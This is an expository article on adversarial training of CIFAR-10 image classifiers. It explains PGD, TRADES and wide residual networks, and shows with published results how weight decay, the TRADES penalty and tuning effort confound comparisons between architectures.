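# How training recipes confound architecture comparisons in adversarial robustness

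## Adversarial training and what an architecture comparison measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier to stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most of the research concerns images. A neural network that classifies ordinary photographs accurately will often misclassify a copy whose pixels have been changed too slightly for a person to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The attack must stay within a threat model, which is a fixed set of permitted perturbations. The standard threat model on CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value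 change by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. The robust accuracies below use this bound or one that differs from it only by rounding.

Most robust networks owe their robustness to adversarial training, in which they train on perturbed images instead of clean ones. Researchers have long suspected that a network's architecture, meaning the number, width and type of its layers, matters too. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify benign images. But researchers can only measure an architecture by testing a trained network, and that network's accuracy also depends on the training recipe: the loss, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the regularisation, any averaging of the weights, the data and the attack used in training.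 Networks with different architectures very often have different recipes as well.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which both are drawn (in practice, the training set). The perturbation $\delta$ has one entry per pixel value, and the threat model $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In the standard threat model, no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon = 8/255$ in absolute value. The loss $L$, normally cross-entropy, is large when the network assigns the correct class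 a low probability. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that this attack does less damage.

Finding the exact worst perturbation is computationally intractable, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write its update as

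$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of this effect, not its size, so every value moves by the full step size $\alpha$. $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ projects the result back into the threat model; for the standard one, it clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The attack starts at a random point in $\mathcal{S}$ and repeats the update a set number of times, which is ten for PGD-10. Gowal and colleagues train with PGD-10 and $\alpha = 2/255$, and ten steps of this size are enough for a pixel value to cross the whole permitted range. They then take an ordinary gradient step on the weights, treating the perturbation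 as a constant.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy against an ideal attacker. For final evaluations, researchers mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training perturbs images using the gradients of the network being trained, so two architectures compared under identical settings still train on different images.

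A widely used variant of the objective is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. The robust error of a classifier equals its natural error (the share of clean images it gets wrong) plus its boundary error (the share it gets right, but which lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across). TRADES has one term for each part:

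$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the network's predicted class probabilities are with and without the perturbation, and it is zero when they agree. This term does not use the label $y$. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how heavily the loss penalizes a change of prediction relative to an error on the clean image. A larger $\beta$ generally raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. At $\delta = 0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient vanishes, so an attack that began exactly at the clean image would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little Gaussian noise to the starting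 point.

### Wide residual networks and their three budgets

Gowal and colleagues remark that most work on CIFAR-10 robustness uses one of two networks, WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10. The notation comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds the output of a few convolutional layers to its own input. In WRN-$d$-$k$, $d$ is the number of convolutional layers and $k$ is a widening factor that multiplies the number of channels. The network has three stages with equal numbers of blocks, which work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions with $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels respectively. Each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions. With $N$ blocks per stage, the depth is $d = 6N + 4$ (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019), so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage, with 160, 320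 and 640 channels in the three stages.

The size of such a network can be measured in at least three ways, which can disagree. A 3 × 3 convolution from $c$ channels to $c$ channels has $9c^2$ weights, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only linearly with the depth. The amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is proportional to those $9c^2$ weights times the number of grid positions. From one stage to the next, the channels double, which multiplies the weights per block by four, while the number of positions falls to a quarter. A block therefore needs about the same arithmetic in every stage, but has sixteen times as many parameters in stage 3 as in stage 1 (7.4 million against 0.46 million in WRN-28-10). Moving one block from the last stage to the first removes almost a fifth of that network's 36.5 million parameters but leaves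 its FLOPs nearly unchanged.

Training time also depends on a network's shape, because a graphics processor computes the channels of one layer in parallel but has to take the layers in sequence. Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared WRN-40-4 with a thin residual network of 1,001 layers. The two had similar parameter counts (8.9 and 10.2 million) and similar errors on clean images, but the wide network trained eight times faster. Training time can also grow more slowly than parameter count. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 has about seven times the parameters of WRN-28-10 and needs about seven times the arithmetic per image, but it took only a little over three times as long to reach its peak validation accuracy (4 hours against 1 hour and 15 minutes). So a claim that one shape of network beats another "at equal size" means little unless its author says whether parameters,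 arithmetic or training time was held equal. In adversarial training, time tends to be the first limit reached, since training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Architecture effect, recipe effect and interaction

Suppose a researcher trains architecture $a$ with recipe $r$ and measures robust accuracy $y_{ar}$. A simple model splits the result into five parts:

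$$y_{ar} = m + A_a + T_r + I_{ar} + e$$

Here $m$ is the average accuracy over all combinations of architecture and recipe. The architecture effect $A_a$ is how far the accuracy of architecture $a$, averaged over the recipes, lies above or below $m$. The recipe effect $T_r$ is the corresponding difference for recipe $r$, averaged over the architectures. The interaction $I_{ar}$ is what remains for this pairing, and it is positive if the recipe suits the architecture unusually well. The last term, $e$, is noise, since accuracy changes slightly when the same network is retrained with another random seed. A comparison is confounded when a difference in $T$ is mistaken for a difference in $A$.

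Real numbers make this less abstract. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained WRN-34-10 and the twice as wide WRN-34-20 with several values of weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. Here are four of their robust accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
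| WRN-34-10 | 48.72 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 49.03 | 53.26 |

The average $m$ is 50.80. Doubling the width gains 0.69 points averaged over the two columns, and the higher weight decay gains 3.85 points averaged over the rows. The interaction terms are 0.19 points in size. In this table, then, changing one setting in the recipe gains more than five times as much as doubling the width.

In an unmatched comparison, architecture 1 comes with recipe 1 and architecture 2 with recipe 2. The difference between the two results is

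$$(A_1 - A_2) + (T_1 - T_2) + (I_{11} - I_{22}) + \text{noise}$$

and nothing in the data separates the first bracket from the second. Read the table along its diagonals and the danger is plain. The wide network with low weight decay loses to the narrow one with high weight decay by 3.16 points; swap the recipes and the wide network wins by 4.54. Anyone who saw only one of these pairs would come away with a confident and badly wrong estimate of what width does. Such pairs are easy to come by in the literature. Pang and colleagues tabulated the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found three different values of weight decay, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training set). Most of those papers set out to compare training methods, but an architecture study that borrows its baselines from them inherits the mixture.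 An unmatched comparison is perfectly good for choosing between two finished models that one could download today. It just does not isolate the architecture.

A matched comparison trains both architectures with one recipe $r$. The recipe effect cancels and leaves

$$(A_1 - A_2) + (I_{1r} - I_{2r}) + \text{noise}$$

In the table, these are the differences within a column, 0.31 points in favor of the wide network at low weight decay and 1.07 at high. Each shows which network is better under its recipe, but the two can differ, and with a strong enough interaction they can even have opposite signs. A shared recipe can also favor one architecture. Gowal and colleagues say that the field developed their learning-rate schedule over years and tuned it to wide residual networks, and they allow that the best schedule may depend on the architecture. A new kind of network may do worse on such a schedule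 only because the schedule suits it poorly.

*ResNet strikes back* (2021) makes the same point about ordinary training on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. It treats accuracy as a function of architecture, training setting and noise, and warns that the best training setting for one design need not be the best for another. Its conclusion is that a common training procedure is not enough to judge the merits of different architectures. The remedy is a separately tuned comparison, in which each architecture gets the best recipe that an equal amount of searching can find for it. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for those recipes, and the difference becomes

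$$(A_1 - A_2) + (T_{r_1} - T_{r_2}) + (I_{1r_1} - I_{2r_2}) + \text{noise}$$

This comparison has the same terms as the unmatched one, but each recipe is now the best one found for its architecture. It therefore measures how much robust accuracy each design can reach when someone trains it well. (In the table, both networks do best at the higher weight decay, so the tuned result is again 1.07.) The comparison requires equal tuning effort for both architectures. If researchers try forty recipes for a new architecture and two for the baseline, the difference in tuning confounds the comparison again.

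The obstacle is compute. Gowal and colleagues train a WRN-28-10 in about an hour and a half on 32 TPU cores, so training two architectures of that size with ten recipes and four seeds each would take 80 runs and 120 hours on the same hardware. Researchers who have the compute for this grid should report all of it. If the rows are architectures and the columns are recipes, each column gives a matched comparison, and the best cell in each row gives the tuned one. Changes in the gap between architectures from column to column show the interaction, which a study with a single recipe cannot detect, however carefully it matches everything else.

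### How large a difference has to be

Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline WRN-28-10 ten times and report a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23 per cent (the match with the average in the table above is a coincidence). Take 0.23 as the standard deviation $\sigma$ from one run to the next. The number of runs $n$ per architecture that will reveal a true difference $\Delta$ is then, by the normal approximation,

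$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{0.83}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For $\Delta = 0.5$ points the formula gives 3.3, which rounds up to four runs of each architecture. For 0.3 points it gives 9.2, which rounds up to ten. A t-test needs about one more run of each architecture in both cases because it has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs.

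These counts are optimistic. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the 95% interval around 0.23 runs from about 0.16 to 0.42. At the upper end, detecting a half-point difference takes twelve runs per architecture instead of four. If the ± stood for the standard error of the ten-run mean, $\sigma$ would be 0.73 and the count would exceed thirty. Noise also varies with the recipe. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues list spreads in robust accuracy between 0.07 and 1.17 points, depending on the weight of the TRADES penalty. Clean accuracy is noisier still in the baseline of Gowal and colleagues, at ± 1.20, so detecting a one-point difference in it takes 23 runs per architecture. Repetition averages away only $e$, so ten runs of an unmatched comparison give a more precise estimate that still includes $T_1 - T_2$.

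Few published comparisons use nearly this many runs. With one run per architecture, the standard error of the difference is $0.23\sqrt{2}$, or 0.33 points. In the table of Pang and colleagues, the wide network's advantage grew from 0.31 to 1.07 points with the higher weight decay. This increase of 0.76 points is calculated from four runs, so its standard error is 0.46 points if their noise resembles that of Gowal and colleagues. The increase could easily be due to chance, but the 3.85-point effect of weight decay is too large for chance to explain.

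Large grids of single results also contain differences that look significant but arise by chance. Gowal and colleagues trained twelve sizes of wide residual network and obtained 51.79% for WRN-28-15 but 51.12% for WRN-34-15, which has six more layers. The gap is about two standard errors, which would look significant in a comparison of only two networks. But twelve networks make 66 pairs, and some will differ by that much by chance. The even deeper WRN-40-15 reached 52.18%, which also suggests that the extra layers did not cause the drop. Reporting only the best of several runs inflates results further. For a single setting, the best of two runs lies on average $0.56\sigma$ above the true mean and the best of ten $1.54\sigma$ above it, or 0.13 and 0.35 points here. Most entries in the tables of Gowal and colleagues are the better of two runs by validation accuracy, so they may have an advantage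 of up to 0.13 points over the ten-run baseline.

The test set also adds sampling error, because it has only 10,000 images. If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/10{,}000}$, which is 0.5 points when $p$ is near 50%. If two networks each had their own test set, the standard error of their difference would be 0.7 points, and most claimed differences between architectures would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

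In practice both networks face the same images, and this helps a great deal. Some images are easy for every network and some are hopeless for every network; they add nothing to the difference between two scores, whichever way the sample falls. Only the images on which the two networks disagree matter. Let $b$ be the share that only the first network gets right under attack and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The difference in robust accuracy is $b - c$, and its standard error on $M$ images is

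$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{M}}$$

If the networks disagree on 10% of the images and score nearly the same overall, the standard error is 0.32 points, less than half the 0.7 points for separate test sets. Calculating it requires each network's result on every image, which a pair of published percentages doesn't provide.

The ± 0.23 comes from ten networks tested on the same images, so it reflects seed noise but not the sampling error that would come from drawing a fresh set of 10,000 images. To estimate the sampling error, one can compute for each image the share of the first architecture's runs that classify it correctly, minus the share for the second. The standard deviation of these 10,000 differences, divided by 100 (the square root of their number), is the sampling error. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the sampling error is 0.2 points. Four runs of each architecture leave a seed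 error of 0.16 points, and the two errors combine to 0.26. (With few runs this total is somewhat too high, because chance flips of borderline images count in both errors.) A lead of half a point is then about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold, although four runs would be enough if seeds were the only source of noise. More runs would reduce the seed error, but the sampling error would hardly change without more test images.

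## Weight decay and the TRADES penalty

Weight decay, the setting that separated the two columns in the example above, has a much larger effect than seed noise of a few tenths of a point. Of the 21 adversarial training methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed, four used a decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. A decay of 0.0005 is common throughout deep learning. Pang and colleagues think 0.0002 became popular because Mądry and colleagues had used it.

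The choice of weight decay has already distorted one comparison. Benchmarks around 2020 found that plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, did about as well as TRADES. But the code for TRADES used a decay of 0.0002, and the plain version that matched it used 0.0005. The two programs also differed in how they started the training attack and handled batch normalisation. According to Pang and colleagues, such differences can shift robust accuracy by about 5 points. When they retrained TRADES with the higher decay, it returned to the top of the AutoAttack ranking.

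### What decay does to the weights

With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\mu$, weight decay changes the update for the weights $w$ of one layer to

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(w) + \mu w\big)$$

The textbook explanation is that small weights make for a smoother function. For most layers of a modern network this can't be right. Batch normalisation rescales the values in each channel to a standard mean and variance, so if it comes directly after a layer, doubling all of that layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) points out that most weights are scale-invariant in this sense and that the output layer is an exception. (In a wide residual network the property holds exactly only for the first convolution in each block, because the block adds the output of the second to its own input before the next normalisation.)

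For a scale-invariant layer only the direction of $w$ matters, and decay controls how fast that direction turns. Scale invariance makes the gradient perpendicular to $w$, with a length proportional to $1/\lVert w\rVert$. Without decay, then, every gradient step lengthens $w$, and the longer $w$ gets, the less the next step turns it. The effective learning rate is proportional to $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Decay shortens $w$ again, and the two forces balance when $2\eta\mu\lVert w\rVert^2 = \eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. At that point each step turns the weights through an angle of about

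$$\frac{\eta\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\mu}$$

Momentum changes the constant but not the square-root dependence. Raising the decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 therefore makes the weights turn about 2.2 times as fast once they reach this balance.

Experiments with ordinary training agree with the algebra. In *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020), the weight norms of a ResNet-101 levelled off early in training with weight decay but kept growing throughout without it. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites two empirical studies that attribute the regularising effect of decay mainly to the higher effective learning rate. The argument also applies to adversarial training, because rescaling such a layer doesn't change the loss on a perturbed image.

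At the output layer, weight decay reduces the size of the scores. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explain this effect with a linear classifier. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $z = y(w\cdot x + b)$ be the score in favor of the correct class, and let the loss be $\log(1+e^{-z})$. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can lower $z$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore lowers every score by the same amount, whereas weight decay scales the scores down.

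Scaling the scores alone does not move the boundary between the classes, but it changes which training images determine the boundary. When the scores are small, the loss is nearly linear, so all images influence the boundary about equally and it settles between the class averages. When the scores are large, images well on the correct side have almost no loss, so the few near the boundary determine its position. A boundary fitted to those few can pass very close to many other images without misclassifying them.

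Galloway and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using logistic regression to separate threes from sevens. An earlier experiment had found an error of 99% under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Strong weight decay reduced this to 64% but raised the error on clean images from 1.6% to about 4%. They also argue that weight decay is a better general defence than adversarial training, a claim not assessed here because the networks discussed below use both. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) argues that the scaling effect is weaker but still present in batch-normalised networks, because their last layer usually has no normalisation after it. It treats the scaling effect and the higher effective learning rate as complementary.

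### Robust accuracy moves, clean accuracy mostly does not

Clean accuracy does not depend on how far a correctly classified image lies from the decision boundary, but robust accuracy does. A change in training that moves the boundary away from the images can therefore raise robust accuracy a great deal and leave clean accuracy where it was. The full results of Pang and colleagues for plain adversarial training show this pattern (all in per cent, robust accuracy under AutoAttack):

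| | Decay 0.0001 | Decay 0.0002 | Decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, clean | 85.87 | 86.14 | 86.07 |
| WRN-34-10, robust | 46.43 | 48.72 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20, clean | 86.21 | 86.73 | 86.97 |
| WRN-34-20, robust | 47.58 | 49.03 | 53.26 |

Between the lowest and the highest decay, the narrower network gains 5.76 points of robust accuracy and 0.20 points of clean accuracy. AutoAttack overturns 46% of its correct predictions at the lowest decay and 39% at the highest. The gain of more than 7 points cited in the paper's abstract was measured under the weaker PGD-10 attack. Pang and colleagues also plotted slices through the decision boundary around a few images and found wider margins at 0.0005. When they trained the same network on clean images only, its final clean accuracy was again similar at all three decay values.

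Training for too long does not seem to be the only reason low decay looks bad. In adversarial training, robust test accuracy often falls late in training while the training loss still improves, and this robust overfitting began earlier at low decay. But the results in the table already come from each run's best checkpoint under PGD-10. Pang and colleagues also reran the two lower values with the learning rate cut at epochs 40 and 45 instead of 100 and 105, just before overfitting set in. Clean accuracy matched that of the high-decay network, but robust accuracy was still lower, so these earlier cuts alone did not make up for low decay.

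The decay sweep of Gowal and colleagues gives a rather different picture. They varied the decay of a WRN-28-10 and left the rest of the recipe alone:

| Decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69 | 45.74 |
| 0.00005 | 84.95 | 49.34 |
| 0.0001 | 85.04 | 50.72 |
| 0.0005 | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| 0.001 | 85.16 | 50.44 |
| 0.005 | 79.47 | 47.61 |

Removing weight decay lowers robust accuracy by 5.06 points, and using ten times the standard value lowers it by 3.19. Robust accuracy changes little between these extremes. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 adds 0.08 points here, compared with 5.76 in the experiments of Pang and colleagues. Noise of 0.23 points is too small to explain that difference.

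Clean accuracy also falls at both ends of the sweep. Without decay it drops by 6.16 points, more than robust accuracy does. Checkpoint selection may explain part of this drop. Gowal and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set, and a network that overfits early presumably reaches that peak before it has finished learning to classify clean images.

Neither paper isolates why the two groups disagree so much about a weight decay of 0.0001. Their networks differ by six layers, which seems too little to matter. Their schedules differ more. Gowal and colleagues train for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, whereas Pang and colleagues train for 110 and cut it only in the last ten. The groups also use different software and different rules for choosing a checkpoint.

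Other results from Pang and colleagues suggest that the effect of weight decay depends a lot on the rest of the recipe. Raising the decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a WRN-34-10 gained 3.47 points with plain adversarial training. It gained only 1.07 points with FastAT, which trains on a one-step attack, and 1.42 with FreeAT, which uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights. FastAT ran for 15 epochs and FreeAT for 24, both with a cyclic learning rate.

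With TRADES at a bound of 0.031, which is almost 8/255, Pang and colleagues obtained 51.85% with the original weight decay and 54.28%, averaged over five runs, with a higher one. The network that Zhang and colleagues released, also trained with the lower decay, scores 53.08% on the same benchmark. Its training stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate fell. The higher decay therefore gains 2.4 points over Pang and colleagues' own low-decay result, but only 1.2 points over the released network. This suggests that an architecture paper that copies an old decay value into a new schedule may weaken its baseline more than that value did under the original schedule.

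### Width and decay together

The earlier example of mismatched recipes left out the lowest weight decay, 0.0001, which four of the surveyed papers used. When both networks use this decay, doubling the width gains 1.15 points. Mismatches involving it are even more misleading than those in the earlier example. If the wide network uses 0.0001 and the narrow one uses 0.0005, the wide one trails by 4.61 points. If the two decays are swapped, the wide one leads by 6.83 points.

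At each decay, at least, the wide network came out ahead under AutoAttack. That agreement disappears with TRADES. Pang and colleagues trained the same two networks with it at two values of decay, and for each value they generated the training attacks in two ways. Batch normalisation can use either the statistics of the current batch or running averages stored during training, and the choice affects the perturbations. The robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 were:

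| Statistics during the training attack | Decay | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored averages | 0.0002 | 51.54 | 50.59 | −0.95 |
| Stored averages | 0.0005 | 53.80 | 54.39 | +0.59 |
| Current batch | 0.0002 | 50.94 | 51.18 | +0.24 |
| Current batch | 0.0005 | 53.83 | 54.22 | +0.39 |

The comparisons in the first two rows are both perfectly matched, but a researcher who used the original TRADES weight decay would report that doubling the width hurts, while one who used 0.0005 would report that it helps.

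The cells have no error bars and appear to be single runs, so it is unclear how much of these differences is real. Pang and colleagues repeated only the WRN-34-10 at the higher decay. They ran it five times and got a mean of 53.94% with a standard deviation of 0.10. Against that mean, the wide network's lead shrinks from 0.59 to 0.45 points. At the 0.031 bound, the same comparison gives a lead of 0.14 points.

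The swing from −0.95 to +0.59 would be convincing by itself, since 1.54 points is about three standard errors if single runs vary as much as those of Gowal and colleagues. But with current-batch statistics, the swing is only 0.15. Averaging the two versions gives a change from −0.36 to +0.49, and −0.36 is within about one and a half standard errors of zero. So the evidence that width does harm at low decay is weak, and the evidence that it helps is no better. This matters because 0.0002 was the most common setting in the survey.

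The clean accuracies in the first two rows suggest that the wide network's advantage is on clean images. At the higher decay, both networks keep 62.9% of their correct predictions under attack, so the wide network has higher robust accuracy only because it classifies more clean images correctly (86.43% against 85.48%). At the lower decay, the wide network is still slightly better on clean images but keeps 59.2% of its correct predictions under attack, compared with 60.5% for the narrow network.

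### Accuracy and stability at different widths

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, had found the same pattern across a larger range of widths. They define perturbation stability as the share of images whose prediction no permitted perturbation can change, whether that prediction is right or wrong. An image is robust exactly when it is both correct and stable:

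$$\{\text{robust}\} = \{\text{correct}\} \cap \{\text{stable}\}$$

A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but can't classify anything. Training makes it more accurate and less stable, and the TRADES penalty $\beta$ sets the balance. Wu and colleagues argue that the real trade-off is between accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy is only a result of it.

Zhang and colleagues had recommended $\beta = 6$. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers tuned this weight on a small ResNet-18 and then applied it to much wider networks to save compute. To see what that does, they trained 34-layer wide residual networks with widening factors 1, 5 and 10 at six values of $\beta$, three times each, for 100 epochs. At $\beta = 6$, clean accuracy rose with width, from 76.26% to 84.44% and 84.90%. Stability fell, from 69.33% to 68.27% and 67.25%. Robust accuracy under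 a 20-step PGD attack depended on both width and penalty:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 | Gain from 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 | −0.27 |
| 9 | 48.01 | 55.34 | 55.29 | −0.05 |
| 12 | 47.87 | 55.61 | 55.98 | +0.37 |
| 15 | 47.15 | 55.49 | 55.96 | +0.47 |
| 18 | 47.02 | 55.43 | 56.43 | +1.00 |
| 21 | 46.26 | 55.31 | 56.07 | +0.76 |

The best penalty is 9 for the thinnest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. When each network uses its best penalty, doubling the width from 5 to 10 gains 0.82 points. At the recommended $\beta = 6$, the same doubling appears to lose 0.27 points, but that is only about one standard error. The evidence is firmer that the wide network's advantage grows with the penalty.

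This is because raising $\beta$ from 6 to 18 improves each network's stability by about the same amount, between 4.8 and 5.5 points, but reduces clean accuracy less in wider networks. The thinnest network loses 6.1 points of clean accuracy, the middle one 4.5 and the widest only 2.7. A wide network has enough capacity to satisfy a stricter penalty without losing many correct predictions.

Wu and colleagues offer a more theoretical reason why wide networks are less stable at a fixed penalty. An attacker can increase the loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the input, anywhere within reach of the attack. They show that for a fully connected network of width $m$ and depth $H$, this gradient is of order at most $\sqrt{mH}$, so the upper bound on the increase in loss grows with width.

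But an upper bound that grows with width doesn't prove that the gradient itself grows. The proof also assumes that the weights stay very close to their random starting values and that the first and last layers never change, and neither assumption holds for a trained wide residual network. In the paper's experiments, gradients measured during training were generally larger in wider networks. Still, $\sqrt{m}$ more than triples between widths 1 and 10, while measured stability fell by about two points, so the theory correctly predicts that stability falls with width but is a poor guide to how much.

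They found a similar interaction without TRADES. The loss in plain adversarial training can be written as the clean loss plus the extra loss that the attack causes, and this extra loss can be given a weight, which is normally 1. Width 10 scored between 0.71 and 1.13 points below width 5 at weights from 1 to 1.75, but 1.68 points above it at a weight of 2. They tried no weight above 2, so the best weight for the widest network may be higher.

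These results all come from PGD. Wu and colleagues also evaluated networks with three other attacks: C&W, which targets the gap between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction; and Square, a random search that needs no gradients. At $\beta = 6$, width 10 trailed width 5 by 0.27 points under PGD but led by 0.88 under C&W, 0.55 under FAB and 0.85 under Square. The headline claim that extra width can lower robust accuracy at a fixed penalty thus depends on the attack. The interaction between width and penalty still appears under the other three attacks, with width 10's lead growing to between 1.7 and 1.9 points at $\beta = 18$.

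For the widest network, tripling the penalty gained 2.06 points under PGD but 0.55 under C&W, 1.38 under FAB and 0.40 under Square. Anyone who tunes $\beta$ with PGD alone will probably overestimate the benefit. DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, showed a smaller shift in the same direction. Its narrow version did best under PGD at $\beta = 6$ and its wide version at 12.

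Wu and colleagues do not state their weight decay. They adapted the released TRADES code, which uses 0.0002, and if they kept that value, their comparison at $\beta = 6$ resembles the setting in which Pang and colleagues found that the wider network did worse. Perhaps the wide network needed stronger regularization in both cases, and either a higher weight decay or a higher TRADES penalty could have provided it. Testing this would require varying width, decay and penalty together, which neither group did.

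### Setting the penalty by width

A full search over $\beta$ is expensive for wide networks. The method that Wu and colleagues propose, Width Adjusted Regularization, does the search on a thin network and transfers the result. Its assumption is that the best ratio between the clean loss and the penalty term stays roughly constant across widths, even though the best $\beta$ doesn't. One tunes $\beta$ on the thin network, records the final ratio $\zeta$ of clean loss $l_{\text{nat}}$ to penalty term $l_{\text{rob}}$, and then updates $\beta$ at every step while training the wide network:

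$$\beta_t = \max\Big(\beta_{t-1} + \alpha\Big(\zeta - \frac{l_{\text{nat}}}{l_{\text{rob}}}\Big),\; 0\Big)$$

If the wide network fits clean images easily but changes its predictions under attack, the ratio falls below $\zeta$ and $\beta$ rises. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1.

They tuned a network with a widening factor of 0.5, which took 18 GPU hours and gave $\beta = 6$ and $\zeta = 30$. The rule then arrived at the following penalties without further search:

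| Network | Best $\beta$ from manual search | $\beta$ from the rule | Robust accuracy, $\beta = 6$ | Robust accuracy, manual search | Robust accuracy, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 9.12 | 47.81 | 48.01 | 48.06 |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 14.37 | 54.45 | 55.61 | 55.62 |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 16.43 | 54.18 | 56.43 | 56.46 |

For the widest network, this took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the thin network, compared with 192 for the manual search. The robust accuracies again come from PGD. The rule is attractive for architecture research because it makes something close to a separately tuned comparison practical, though only for one setting.

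Under AutoAttack, the WRN-34-10 trained with the rule reached 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the released TRADES network. The schedules also differ, so the whole 1.65-point gain can't be attributed to the rule. Pang and colleagues reached 54.28% by raising the weight decay and leaving the penalty unchanged. The 54.73% is also slightly puzzling, because the network that Wu and colleagues trained at $\beta = 18$ scored only 54.06% under FAB alone. AutoAttack includes FAB, so a network's AutoAttack score can't be higher than its FAB score. These are two different networks, but their penalties are so similar that one would expect the AutoAttack result to be the lower of the two.

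The best penalty for a given width also changes with the recipe, so a formula for $\beta$ based on width alone would not give the best value for both recipes tested on WRN-34-10. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on that network with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training. Robust accuracy under PGD was 59.01% at $\beta = 6$, 59.34% at 12 and 58.72% at 18. Tuning gained only 0.33 points, compared with 2.25 without the weight perturbation, when the best $\beta$ was 18.

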